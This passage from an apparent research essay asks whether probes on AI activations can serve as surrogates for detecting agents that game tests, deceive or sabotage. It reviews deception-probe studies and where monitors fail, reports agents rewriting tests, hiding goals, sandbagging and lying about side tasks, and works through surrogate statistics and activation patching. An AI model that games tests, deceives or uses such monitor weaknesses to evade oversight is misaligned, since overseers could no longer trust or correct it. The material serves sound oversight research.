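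Trained BERT did poorly on this test. Sentiment probes beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on 100 randomised copies at any layer. Part-of-speech probes passed only in the middle layers. Much of the information was already in the words themselves, and random layers passed it along. The result was better for a different language model, Pythia-160m. Its last trained layers predicted the latitude and longitude of places clearly better than randomised ones did, although the raw word representations already explained about 45% of the variance.

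A similar problem probably affects "shortcut" probes, since information about the text of a rewritten test file would also pass through random layers. Jiang and colleagues did not run the probe on randomised networks, but they did train a classifier on 22 simple features of the finished files, without using the agent's activations. Its within-problem AUC was 0.985, compared with 0.987 for the best probe on activations saved as the agent wrote and 0.998 for a probe on activations from the model rereading the finished files. Almost all of the predictive power was therefore available in the code. Activations saved during writing are still useful, because they are available before the agent finishes and combining them with the file features raised the AUC to 0.997. But these figures don't show that a probe has found an internal idea of cheating.

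*AgentDecept* contains an even clearer case of activations predicting a model's output without helping to produce it. Gemini's activations are not public, so Zhang and colleagues fed its transcripts to a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained the probe on that model's activations. These could not have influenced what Gemini had already written, yet the AUROC was still 0.979. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports that even within a single model, success at detecting deception did not match success at controlling it.

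### Probes for deception

Deception is probably the human-named concept that researchers have tested most directly against behaviour. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained linear probes on models instructed to be honest or dishonest, and on short role-plays in which a character had a reason to tell the truth or to deceive. They then tested the probes on models that deceived without being told to, for example about insider trading, and reported recall of at least 96% at a 1% false-alarm rate. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, replicated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, recall was 73.2%. The probes are still useful for detecting deception, but they miss about one lie in four, rather than the one in 25 that the original figure implied.

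von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, examined what such probes respond to. They had Llama 3.3 70B answer questions as itself and as characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. At separating the true answers from the false ones, Goldowsky-Dill's role-play probe reached an AUROC of 0.941 and the instruction probe 0.862. But every false answer came with a character prompt and every true one without, so the prompt alone gave the label away. When the researchers placed both answers after the same character prompt, the AUROCs fell to 0.819 and 0.438.

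Whether 0.438 is a failure depends on the definition of T. A flat-earther character who says the Earth is flat isn't lying if the statement is judged by the character's beliefs. Von Klinski and colleagues count it as a lie because the ordinary assistant "knows" better and the user receives the same falsehood either way. An overseer could reasonably use the character's beliefs instead, but would have to choose that definition before looking at the scores.

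Another of their tests used pairs in which the true answer disobeys a formatting instruction and the false one obeys it, such as "(13)" and "[11]" when the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. On such pairs the two probes scored 0.393 and 0.170, well below guessing, and almost every other earlier probe did badly too. Honesty and obedience had mostly occurred together in the training data, and much of what the probes had learned to detect was apparently obedience. This matters for the coding agent because Jiang and colleagues' prompt told it to make the tests pass by any means necessary, so rewriting the tests was in a sense obedient. A "shortcut" probe that had learned to detect disobedience might catch this cheating when users forbid shortcuts but miss it under a prompt like this one.

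Better training data helped. Von Klinski and colleagues added questions on which the prompt demands a false answer, and the resulting linear probe scored 0.976 on the shared character prompts. It also scored 1.000 on the bracket test, which is less impressive because they had designed the training data to separate truth from obedience. Other confusions surely remain. On the newer model Gemma 4, an earlier probe passed all of their tests for known confusions almost perfectly but scored 0.171 on the shared character prompts. Probe performance generally depends heavily on the prompt. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), the design of the system prompt explained 70.6% of the variation in performance among 2,000 deception probes, more than the choice of layer or training data did.

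The strongest results so far come from Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*. They narrowed the concept from deception to "knowing falsehood", a statement that the model believes to be false, and trained their probes mostly on cases where the conversation itself shows whether a statement qualifies, such as a claim that contradicts an earlier tool result. The training set contains 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. They tested the probes on agents doing an ordinary computing task, which in some runs also had instructions to carry out a hidden side task. After each action they appended a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", supplied the answers "Yes" and "No" themselves, and took the difference between the probe's scores for the two.

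On two sets of such tasks, the best probes reached AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980, slightly above the best AI monitors that read only the agent's visible actions (0.977 and 0.976). The gap was wider at a strict 1% false-alarm rate, where the best probe on the largest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than a strong text monitor did.

This is better evidence for P2 than a probe trained on examples of cheating can give, because Hollinsworth and colleagues defined the concept, falsehood, separately from the decision it predicted, sabotage. The negative cases also included steps from the sabotage runs before the sabotage began, when the agent already had its secret instructions, so the probe could not succeed just by detecting those instructions. However, the result depends partly on the appended question, which turns an act of sabotage into a lie about sabotage.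 On the longer tasks the researchers had to ask specifically about a "hidden side task" because vaguer wording caused too many false alarms, so an overseer who doesn't know what to ask may do worse.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also give evidence that probes detect more than what is in the text. They took two fine-tuned models that both deny having a certain hidden goal, one truthfully and one falsely. With the models' reasoning removed, the transcripts look alike, and no reader could tell which denial is false. The probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995, so in this case the activations must contain information about the model that is absent from its words.

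Across eight models with other hidden goals, the probe's AUROC was above 0.90 for five, 0.81 and 0.83 for two, and 0.63 for one trained to underperform at mathematics. One model promotes a fictional cloud company to business customers and denies doing so. The probe detected these denials almost perfectly, but when the model denied the goal to free users, the probe caught only 2% of the denials at a 2% false-alarm rate, which is no better than flagging at random. The researchers suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when serving free users. If so, a low score in that setting would measure the concept correctly but would not predict what the model does for other customers.

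Part of the difficulty is that nobody can be sure when a model is lying. Cooney and colleagues note that a model trained to say the sky is green may believe it, or may produce the sentence by reflex, and in either case a lie detector that reports no lie is correct. They therefore trained 13 models whose written reasoning states the hidden belief. On these models, detectors that used activations or answer probabilities had a median balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 0.50 to 0.65, where 0.50 is chance. On models that lied because of a prompt, the medians were 0.81 to 0.85. Hollinsworth and colleagues later got much better results on seven of the trained models, so the low scores were at least partly due to the probes. But using the probability that each model gave to admitting or denying a lie worked about as well as their probe, with a median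 AUROC of 0.913 compared with 0.908 for the probe.

### Concepts chosen because they predict

With all these probes, researchers start from a human-named concept and then test how well its score predicts behaviour. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reverses this order. In this system, built at the research lab Transluce, an encoder reads the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and keeps, for each token, the 16 strongest of 32,768 learned directions. A decoder, a lightly modified copy of the same model, receives only these "concepts" and has to predict the text that follows. The researchers train both parts together on web pages, then freeze the encoder and train the decoder to answer questions about the model, such as whether it assumes that the user is a woman. The encoder does not receive the question, so it has to pass on concepts that help with many questions.

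This method keeps a direction if it helps with prediction, whereas a sparse autoencoder keeps one if it helps to reconstruct the activations. After enough training, the decoder answered questions about the user's gender and age as well as a comparable system that reads the activations in full, so the 16 concepts kept almost all the information useful for this task. In the first stage of training, however, the target is the real continuation of each web page rather than the model's own behaviour. Huang and colleagues also tried to predict what the model itself would write, and that worked slightly worse.

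An automatic system names the concepts last, using the passages where each one is strongest. When the model took a user to be a man, the relevant concepts included one described as the word "Jeff" and another as the name "Luis". These concepts helped predict the right answer, but no overseer would have chosen them to define "male". This kind of training builds in something like P2 but leaves P1 in doubt.

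A concept score that predicts a decision can also leave the explanation open. When the model refuses a harmful request, its explanation usually mentions the user's safety, whereas the decoder's mentions legal liability, and concepts with descriptions about liability are indeed active. Huang and colleagues are right to treat this application as speculative, because both explanations predict the same refusal and predictive accuracy can't decide between them. This hardly matters if the score is used as an alarm, but an overseer who wants to argue that a new version cheats less because the shortcut concept is weaker needs that concept to be named correctly.

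### How often an alarm is right

Return to the coding agent that games 1 task in 10,000, and give the overseer a good alarm, with 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate. In a million tasks, the agent games 100, and the alarm catches 90 of them. It also goes off on 1% of the 999,900 honest tasks, which is 9,999 times. Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms are true, or about 0.9%. In general, with a share *p* of bad cases, recall *r* and false-alarm rate *f*:

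*P(bad | alarm) = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)*

How often an alarm is right depends on the share of bad cases. In Jiang and colleagues' data, about a fifth of the runs contained a shortcut, and the same alarm would be right 96% of the time. AUROC, recall and the false-alarm rate would be identical in both settings, so an overseer couldn't detect the difference from them.

If 1 task in 10,000 is bad, the overseer would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 11,000 for half the alarms to be true. Published test sets are often far too small to confirm such a rate. Even if a probe raised no false alarms on the 295 honest runs in *AgentDecept*, its actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 1%. The rate also depends on whether false alarms are counted per turn or per run. Those runs averaged 16 turns, and a probe that raises false alarms on 1% of turns would raise at least one in about 15% of 16-turn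 runs if its errors were independent.

### Uses of a correlate

An alarm that is wrong 99 times in 100 can still save a lot of work. The overseer finds 90 of the 100 gamed tasks by checking the 10,089 flagged ones, and would have to check 900,000 at random to find as many. A second alarm with the same error rates, applied only to the flagged tasks, would leave 81 true alarms and about 100 false ones if the two alarms make independent mistakes. Two probes trained on similar data probably share mistakes, since an honest edit to a test file could trigger both, so a text monitor or a person is a better second check.

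Barez and colleagues consider probes suitable for this kind of triage, for auditing what information a model holds, and for suggesting hypotheses to test with causal experiments. They advise against using probe results to judge whether a model is safe. Some limited judgements still seem defensible. A burst of confirmed alarms after an update is a good reason to stop the release, but the absence of alarms is much weaker evidence that the update is safe.

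This is because the overseer can hardly check what the alarm misses. In the example, the alarm does not go off on 989,911 tasks, 10 of which are gamed. If the overseer checks a random 10,000 of these, they will most likely find no gaming, but there could still be almost 300 missed cases. They know of 90 gamed tasks and can rule out only totals above about 390. If the same procedure finds 60 after an update, the agent may be cheating less, or it may be cheating in ways that the probe misses more often. The overseer cannot tell which from the probe's accuracy on the old version.

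## Prentice's criterion: whether the concept captures the whole effect

To conclude from a lower "shortcut" score that an update has made the agent cheat less, an overseer needs a score that changes when the decision changes. In the 1980s, researchers often called a measure a surrogate if it was easy to take and correlated well with the true endpoint. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a much stricter definition, by which a measure S is a surrogate for the true endpoint T if a test of whether the treatment affects S is also a valid test of whether it affects T. He considered also requiring S to predict the size of the effect on T, but thought a definition based only on whether there is an effect would be much easier to apply.

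### The definition and its conditions

Prentice wrote his conditions in terms of failure rates over time. For a surrogate measured once, the case treated in *On the role of surrogates in the efficient estimation of treatment effects* (2020), they come down to:

- Capture: among cases with the same S, T is equally common in both arms, so *P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)*.
- Prediction: T is more common at some values of S than at others.
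- No cancelling: the change does not shift S in ways whose effects on T exactly offset each other.

Prediction is close to P2 in the overseer's argument, and capture is the statistical side of P3. If capture holds, the share of gamed tasks in an arm is

*P(T = 1 | Z) = Σ P(T = 1 | S = s) × P(S = s | Z)*

where the sum runs over the values of S. The change Z appears only in the last factor, so it can alter gaming only by altering how often each score occurs.

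Suppose that an overseer runs the old and new versions of the coding agent on 1,000 tasks each and splits the "shortcut" score into high and low. The numbers are invented:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| High score | 120 of 200 tasks gamed (60%) | 300 of 500 (60%) |
| Low score | 80 of 800 (10%) | 50 of 500 (10%) |
| All tasks | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 350 of 1,000 (35%) |

Training has raised the share of high scores from 20% to 50%, and gaming has risen by 15 percentage points. All of this rise goes through S, since it equals the 30-point increase in high scores multiplied by the 50-point gap in gaming between high and low scores.

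Now suppose training leaves the share of high scores at 20% but doubles gaming on low-score tasks, from 10% to 20%. Gaming rises from 20% to 28% overall, but a test on the score shows no effect. The capture condition rules out this kind of error.

Cancelling can occur only if S has more than two values. If the agent games 10% of tasks with a low score, 30% with a medium score and 50% with a high score, training might move 100 tasks from medium to low and another 100 from medium to high. The first change prevents 20 gamed tasks and the second adds 20, so the scores change but the total number of gamed tasks does not. Prentice thought such exact offsetting would rarely matter, though he wanted researchers to justify ruling it out.

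To check whether S captures the treatment's whole effect on T, researchers usually fit two regressions, as *Surrogacy Validation for Time-to-Event Outcomes with Illness-Death Frailty Models* (2022) describes. The first estimates the effect without S, and the second adds S to see whether the effect disappears. In the table, this means comparing the two versions within each row.

In Prentice's main example, capture depends on where one draws the line between values of S. His colleagues wanted to compare breast cancer screening programmes by counting advanced cancers instead of deaths. For capture to hold, screening must not change the death rate among women without an advanced cancer, so "advanced" has to include nearly every dangerous tumour. Screening also must not change the death rate among women with an advanced cancer, so the category has to be narrow enough for them to face similar risks.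 Widening the category to meet the first requirement makes the second harder to meet.

Splitting a continuous "shortcut" score into high and low creates the same problem. If "high" covers a wide range, training can push scores higher within that range. Gaming on high-score tasks then rises above 60% even though the number of high scores stays the same. The overseer can avoid this by keeping the score continuous or by using several scores, since Prentice allowed S to include a list of measurements and their history.

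Prentice also tied the definition to the treatments being compared. Blood pressure might serve as a surrogate for heart disease when researchers compare drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not when they compare drugs that lower cholesterol. By the same reasoning, an overseer can validate a "shortcut" score only for a particular kind of change, such as new system prompts or a certain type of training.

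### A whole layer and a few numbers from it

A neural network's architecture can guarantee, without any experiment, that a complete layer captures the whole effect of some changes, whereas no set of blood tests is guaranteed to capture everything a drug does. If every path from the input to the output passes through a layer, later layers work only from its activations *h*, so the output is some function *F(h)*. When the change is a new prompt, two runs with the same *h* have the same chance of gaming, whichever prompt produced it. The complete layer therefore meets the capture condition.

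A language model's next token depends on the layer's activations at all the tokens so far, so the overseer has to consider their whole history. This is close to Prentice's original condition, in which the rate of the true endpoint at each moment depends on the treatment only through the surrogate's history up to then.

However, the complete layer is useless as an endpoint because almost any new prompt changes thousands of activations. A test on *h* would find an effect even when gaming stayed the same. An overseer needs a few named scores instead, and these may not capture the whole effect.

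Suppose a layer has only two activations and the agent games a task whenever their sum exceeds 5. A probe with *w* = (1, 0) uses only the first. The old prompt produces *h* = (3, 1) and a new prompt produces *h* = (3, 4). The probe's score is 3 both times, but the sum rises from 4 to 7 and the agent starts gaming the task. A real probe captures the whole effect if, at any given score, the rest of the layer either has no bearing on gaming or is unaffected by the change in prompt.

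Even the complete layer can fail if training changes the weights after it, because *F* is then a different function. In the toy network, training might lower the threshold from 5 to 3. The activations (3, 1), which previously led to honest work, would then lead to gaming, and no measurement at the layer would reveal the difference.

| Change | Does the complete layer capture its effect? |
|---|---|
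| New prompt | Yes |
| Edit of activations at or before the layer, with *h* recorded after the edit | Yes |
| Training that alters only the weights before the layer | Yes |
| Training that alters weights after the layer | Not guaranteed |
| New tools or file permissions for the agent | Not guaranteed |

The last row covers effects that bypass the network. If someone makes the test files read-only, the same output from the model leads to a different submission. The row above it matters most for the running example, because ordinary training alters weights throughout the network. Developers could freeze the weights after the layer and train only those before it, but that would limit what the training can achieve. Unless they do, experiments are needed to test whether the concept captures the whole effect of training, much as in medicine.

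### Bottlenecks and leakage

A concept bottleneck model has a layer of this kind that is small enough for a person to read. The layer's scores capture the whole effect of any change to the input, but the concepts they stand for may not, because of leakage. For example, "bone spur" scores of 0.93 and 0.97 might both mean that a spur is present, while *f* uses the difference between them as a clue to something else in the X-ray. The concept would then miss that part of the effect.

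*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines a representation as sufficient for a concept if it retains all the information about the concept, and minimal if it retains nothing else. Training a score to predict a concept encourages sufficiency but does little to make the score minimal.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measured the excess. They used mutual information, *I(a; b)*, which is the amount by which knowing *a* reduces uncertainty about *b*. For a true concept *c*, its score *ĉ* and the correct answer *y*, concepts-task leakage is

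*CTL = max(0, (I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)) / H(y))*

where *H(y)* is the total uncertainty about *y*. CTL is zero if the score is no more informative about the answer than the true concept is. A companion measure, interconcept leakage (ICL), compares how informative two scores are about each other with how informative the true concepts are.

Leakage can be severe even when a model's accuracy is perfect. Parisini and colleagues trained two bottleneck models to sort pictures of coloured 3D shapes into 12 classes using six concepts. Both predicted the concepts and the classes with an accuracy of 1.000. The researchers then replaced every predicted score with the true value of its concept. One model still classified the pictures perfectly, but the other's accuracy fell by 0.674, to about a third. This second model had been trained with less weight on the concepts, and its *f* had come to depend on extra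 information in the scores. An overseer who knew the true concepts in every picture would have predicted its decisions badly.

Across six synthetic datasets, CTL's correlation with this kind of loss ranged from 0.54 to 0.84, though the weakest correlation could be due to chance (p = 0.059). Leakage rose in 8 of 9 types of model when the researchers removed about a third of the concepts, and in 7 of 9 when they made the task too complicated for a simple *f*. In both cases, the scores carried information that the task required but the named concepts could not supply in a usable form. A list of concepts for a coding agent would almost certainly be incomplete too, so leakage seems likely there, although these experiments did not test agents.

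Rounding each score to 0 or 1 before it reaches *f* brought both leakage measures close to zero. This lowered accuracy only slightly when concepts were missing, but more when *f* was too simple (from 0.998 to 0.854 on the 3D shapes). Concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a list of numbers, leaked at every setting the researchers tried. Giving more weight to the concepts in training increased the information that each list contained about other concepts.

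A low leakage score does not guarantee that the concepts capture the whole effect either. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a leakage score (CTL) of 0.052 for an ordinary bottleneck model, 0.098 and 0.108 for two more flexible designs, and 0.002 for a fourth. The fourth has the lowest score only because it predicts the answer from the image itself and not from its concepts, so an effect can reach the answer without passing through the concept scores at all.

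Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that researchers are wrong to treat all leakage as a fault. A set of concepts *C* is complete if, once *C* is known, the input *X* adds almost nothing to a prediction of the answer *Y* (*I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0*). This is the capture condition with the input in place of the treatment. Espinosa Zarlenga points out that real sets of concepts are rarely complete, so a model that uses only those concepts will be inaccurate. On a bird identification task with only 22 concepts, a model without leakage identified 47.6% of the birds. A model with 500 additional unnamed numbers in its bottleneck identified 73.3% and predicted the named concepts about as well as the first model did. Its answers also improved when someone corrected its concepts, because it had been trained to give the right answer from corrected concepts.

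This is a good argument for using such a model to identify birds, and even a partial explanation can help a user. It is less reassuring for an overseer who wants a surrogate, because most of the extra 26 percentage points presumably come through the unnamed numbers. A new kind of input could change the model's decisions through those numbers without changing the 22 concepts. Prentice's definition permits the overseer to add the 500 numbers to S, but most of S would then have no name.

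Passing Prentice's test therefore does not show that a score measures its concept. A score identical to the decision would pass, because the change cannot add any information about the decision once T is known. Jiang and colleagues' probes might do well on capture for a similar reason, and an overseer would still have to establish P1 separately.

### Completeness and faithfulness

For networks without a built-in bottleneck, explainability researchers developed a related test well before the current work on leakage. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, asked whether concept scores are "sufficient statistics" for a model's output, meaning that nothing else in the activations would help to predict it. They trained a small network to reconstruct a layer's activations from the concept scores alone, passed the result through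 the rest of the model, and measured accuracy. The completeness score is

*(accuracy from the concepts − chance) / (accuracy of the model − chance)*

For a film review classifier with an accuracy of 0.9, four concepts reached a completeness of 0.97. Given a chance accuracy of 0.5, predictions from the concepts alone were correct about 89% of the time.

A concept can matter to a model without being enough to predict its output, and leaving out one concept can make the rest useless for prediction. Yeh and colleagues describe a model whose output is 1 if an odd number of concepts are present. Someone who knows all the concepts except one can only guess the output, because the missing concept decides whether the total is odd. Completeness is then 0, even though the model uses every known concept.

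Completeness is stricter than capture in some ways and weaker in others. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) derives a formula for the best accuracy that one yes-or-no concept allows. For the old version in the first table, this is 0.84, because the best strategy is to guess "gamed" at a high score (right 60% of the time) and "honest" at a low one (right 90% of the time). For the new version, it is 0.75. On the completeness scale, with the agent's own decisions as the target, the score falls from 0.68 to 0.50, although S captures the whole effect of training. Capture requires only that knowing the version adds nothing once S is known, so S need not determine every decision.

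Completeness can also be high for a worthless concept. If the agent games 1 task in 10,000, always guessing "honest" is right 99.99% of the time, which gives a completeness of 0.9998 whatever the concept is. An overseer using completeness for rare decisions should first balance the number of gamed and honest cases.

Kumar and Ahuja objected in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, presented at the computer vision conference CVPR 2026, that tests like this one depend too much on the network that does the reconstruction. Their alternative, SURF, predicts each output as a weighted sum of the concept scores, using the weights that the explanation itself assigns. They compared the two approaches on a perfect explanation, taken from the model's own final layer, and on random ones. A good test should rate the perfect explanation highest. Yeh and colleagues' method recovered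 the model's top answer for 9% of images from the perfect explanation but for 97.6% from random concepts. SURF's error was 0 for the perfect explanation and 0.883 for the random one.

That error is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and the predicted ones, so it runs from 0 to 1. Kumar and Ahuja applied SURF to seven methods of finding concepts in an image classifier. A sparse autoencoder did best, with an error of 0.195, so about a fifth of the predicted probability was on the wrong classes. Its predictions still matched the classifier's top answer for 99.2% of images. Another method, ICE, matched the top answer for 98.9% with an error of 0.628.

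Matching the top answer is a weak test for an overseer concerned with rare decisions. An update that doubles a one-in-10,000 chance of gaming leaves "honest" as the top answer on almost every task. The effect would appear in the rest of the distribution, which SURF includes. But a large error in SURF doesn't prove that capture fails, since S may predict T by a rule that isn't a weighted sum. SURF also applies only to the final layer, and concepts such as "shortcut" may be easier to find earlier in a network.

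### Noise, common causes and small samples

Even a concept that captures the whole effect can fail Prentice's test if the score is noisy. If the rows of the first table give the true state of the concept, and the probe is wrong on a random 10% of tasks, the old version games 45% of tasks with a high reading and the new version games 55%. For tasks with a low reading, the figures are 11% and 15%. The rates for high readings differ because 31% of the old version's high readings are false, compared with only 10% of the new version's. An overseer who applied the old version's rates to the new version's readings would expect gaming on 28% of tasks, but the true figure is 35%.

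The overseer can correct for this if they know the error rate *e*. The true share of tasks with the concept is *(observed share − e) / (1 − 2e)*, which turns the observed 26% and 50% back into 20% and 50%. The correction assumes the probe is equally reliable on both versions, so someone has to label cases from the new version too to check this. Noise is probably a bigger problem for probes on ordinary networks than for bottleneck models, because Koh and colleagues' bottleneck models predicted clinical features much better than such probes did.

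A cause that S and T share is harder to deal with. In the next example, hard tasks produce more high scores and also more gaming at any given score. Training acts on gaming only by raising the scores:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Hard task, high score | 160 of 200 gamed (80%) | 320 of 400 (80%) |
| Hard task, low score | 120 of 300 (40%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| Easy task, high score | 10 of 50 (20%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
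| Easy task, low score | 0 of 450 (0%) | 0 of 300 (0%) |
| All with a high score | 170 of 250 (68%) | 360 of 600 (60%) |
| All with a low score | 120 of 750 (16%) | 40 of 400 (10%) |

Training has no other effect, but an overseer who looks only at the last two rows would think that it also reduces gaming by another route. Many of the new high scores come from easy tasks, on which the agent rarely cheats, and this lowers the average rate of gaming among high scores. Randomisation doesn't prevent this error, because it balances the arms as wholes, not the groups within them that end up with the same score.

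The usual reply is to compare similar cases. *Causal Effect Estimation Under Uncertain Statistical Surrogacy* (2026) requires T to be independent of the treatment once we condition on S *and* the patient's characteristics at the start. This works in the table, where the two versions agree in every row that specifies difficulty. An overseer can match cases more closely than a doctor can, by running both versions many times on exactly the same tasks. But a shared cause can also arise during a run. For example, a failed first attempt may raise both the agent's "shortcut" score and its chance of gaming, and matching the tasks will not remove that shared cause.

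Shared causes can also let a poor surrogate pass Prentice's test. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) relates an objection by the statisticians Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin that a measure can pass even when the treatment changes the outcome of patients whose surrogate it doesn't change. The test can't rule this out because it compares different patients who have the same S. *Principal causal effect identification and surrogate endpoint evaluation by multiple trials* (2015) describes Steffen Lauritzen's "strong surrogate", which avoids the problem by requiring S to block every causal path from treatment to outcome. Researchers can't check that requirement from a table of scores and decisions. Prentice thought they would usually need biological or mechanistic arguments as well as data. With a neural network, they can inspect the wiring and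 edit the activations, which gives them a much better basis for such arguments than anything available to him.

The most awkward objection is that small studies pass the test more easily. An overseer concludes that the score captures the whole effect after finding no difference between versions at the same score, but too little data can hide a real difference. Suppose that, in the first table, training also raises gaming on low-score tasks from 10% to 13%. With 1,000 tasks in each arm, a standard significance test would miss this increase about six times in ten, and the overseer might wrongly conclude that the score captures the whole effect.

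It is better to decide in advance how large a difference would matter and then collect enough data to rule it out. With about 6,900 low-score tasks in each arm, an overseer could estimate the difference in gaming to within one percentage point. That number would be enormous for a clinical trial but is modest for an experiment on a model. If the agent games only 1 task in 10,000, however, the overseer needs about 300,000 tasks per arm to estimate the difference to within half that rate, and someone has to check them all. This is more than the 235,000 needed to detect a doubling of gaming directly, so the surrogate saves effort only if one validation serves for many later changes.

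Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" that many measures would meet his criterion. He pointed to a large prevention trial in which the treated group smoked less and had lower blood pressure and cholesterol, without the expected reduction in deaths from heart disease. He suggested, as one possible reason, that lowering a risk factor may never fully undo the damage from earlier years. A network carries no separate record of past damage, since only the current values of its weights affect what it does. But requiring exactly the same relation between S and T in both arms is as strict for networks as for patients. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision-making*, describe how statisticians moved from testing whether a surrogate is perfect to estimating how strong it is. An overseer would probably also accept a score that captures most of an effect, if they could find out how much it misses.

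## How much of an effect passes through the concept

In 1992 the statisticians Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin proposed to estimate how much of a treatment's effect a surrogate accounts for. Their measure, the proportion explained, is

*PE = 1 − β_S / β*

where *β* is the effect of the treatment on the true endpoint and *β_S* is the effect that remains after researchers adjust for the surrogate. If S captures the whole effect, *β_S* is 0 and the proportion is 1. If adjusting for S makes no difference, the proportion is 0. They wanted the lower end of its confidence interval to lie above some level, such as 0.5 or 0.75, before anyone relied on the surrogate.

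### A proportion that can exceed one

Few trials can meet that standard. *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments* (Buyse and Molenberghs, 1998) illustrates this with a trial of interferon-alpha in 190 patients with macular degeneration, an eye disease that gradually destroys vision. T was losing at least three lines on a vision chart after a year, and S was losing at least two lines after six months. The drug turned out to be harmful, with 54% of patients on it losing at least three lines, compared with 38% on placebo. Measured as the logarithm of an odds ratio, the effect was 0.66 before adjusting for S and 0.36 after, so the proportion explained was 0.45, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.30 to 4.35.

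Even with ten times as many patients and the same results, the interval would have run from 0.22 to 0.75. It is so wide because the total effect *β* is in the denominator, and *β* usually can't be estimated precisely in trials where a surrogate is needed.

The estimate of 0.45 is also surprisingly low, given that early loss of vision multiplied the odds of later loss by about 18.5 within the arms and interferon affected both outcomes by nearly the same amount. Buyse and Molenberghs explain that the proportion combines these two relations. For continuous endpoints in standardised units, it equals the correlation between the surrogate S and the true endpoint T within arms, divided by the relative effect, which is the treatment's effect on T divided by its effect on S. If the correlation is 0.9 and the treatment's effect on T is half its effect on S, the proportion explained is 180%.

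The proportion of an effect that passes through the concept can also be negative. In an earlier example, a round of training halved the gaming that went with a high "shortcut" score, which removed 1.5 percentage points, but added 2 points of gaming that the probe didn't detect. Gaming rose by 0.5 points overall, so the proportion was −1.5/0.5, or −300%. The two amounts are informative separately, but the proportion is not much use when they have opposite signs.

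### Two answers to one question

Mediation analysis, which economists and epidemiologists developed to trace an effect along its routes, starts from the separate amounts. The indirect effect of a change is the part that passes through the concept, and the direct effect is the rest. To define them for the coding agent, let

*G(a, b) = Σ P(T = 1 | S = s, version a) × P(S = s | version b)*

be the share of tasks that an agent would game if it had version *a*'s gaming rate at each score and version *b*'s scores. The total effect of training is *G(new, new) − G(old, old)*.

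In the previous section's first table, training raised the share of high-score tasks from 20% to 50%, and both versions gamed 60% of high-score tasks and 10% of low-score ones. Now suppose that the new version games 30% of low-score tasks. Gaming then rises from 20% to 45%, or from 200 to 450 tasks in every 1,000. The four combinations are:

| Gamed tasks per 1,000 | Old version's scores | New version's scores |
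|---|---|---|
| Old version's gaming rates | 200 | 350 |
| New version's gaming rates | 360 | 450 |

With the old gaming rates, the shift in scores accounts for 150 of the 250 additional gamed tasks, or 60%. With the new rates, the same shift accounts for 90, or 36%.

Both figures are right because the two effects overlap. Training moves 300 tasks from a low score to a high one, and it also makes the agent 20 percentage points more likely to game a task with a low score. That increase doesn't apply to the 300 tasks once they have a high score, so the two figures differ by 20% of 300, or 60 gamed tasks.

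Which figure to use depends on the overseer's purpose. An overseer who applies the old version's records to the new version's scores will predict 350 gamed tasks, which covers 60% of the rise. One who plans to push the new version's scores back to their old levels can expect to prevent 90 gamed tasks, or 36% of the rise. The two figures average 48%. A simple linear regression adjusted for S, as Freedman and colleagues suggested, gives about 45% for these data, but that figure would change if the overseer ran more tasks on one version than on the other. Buyse and Molenberghs advise first testing whether the treatment's effect varies with S. It plainly does here, so it is best to report the whole table.

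The values in the two mixed cells, 350 and 360, are calculated on the assumption that a task moved from a low score to a high one would be gamed as often as the tasks that already had high scores. This assumption can be false if S and T share a cause, as in the example of hard and easy tasks. Medical researchers usually have to rely on it, but with a neural network, researchers can come close to running the experiments that the mixed cells describe.

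### Setting the concept by hand

Suppose that the change is a new system prompt, which leaves the weights alone. Let *v* be a direction of length 1 that represents "shortcut" at some layer, so that *p = v·h* is the strength of the concept in the activations *h*. An overseer can patch the old strength into the new run:

1. Run the agent with the old prompt and record *p_old*.
2. Run it on the same task with the new prompt, up to the chosen layer, and record *p_new*.
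3. Replace *h* with *h + (p_old − p_new)v*, which resets the concept and leaves every perpendicular direction as it was.
4. Let the later layers continue from the altered activations, and record the decision.

Doing this over many tasks gives the cell that combines the new prompt's gaming rates with the old prompt's scores. Patching in the opposite direction gives the other mixed cell.

Ablation removes the concept's strength altogether, as in the amnesic probing described earlier. Steering moves it by a chosen amount. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, also used capping, which lowers the strength only where it exceeds a threshold. With *v* = (1, 0), these edits have the following effects on a token where the concept is strong and one where it is weak:

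| Edit | New activations | Strong: (3, 4) | Weak: (0.5, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching in a strength of 1 | *h + (1 − p)v* | (1, 4) | (1, 4) |
| Ablation to zero | *h − pv* | (0, 4) | (0, 4) |
| Steering by −2 | *h − 2v* | (1, 4) | (−1.5, 4) |
| Capping at 2 | *h − max(0, p − 2)v* | (2, 4) | (0.5, 4) |

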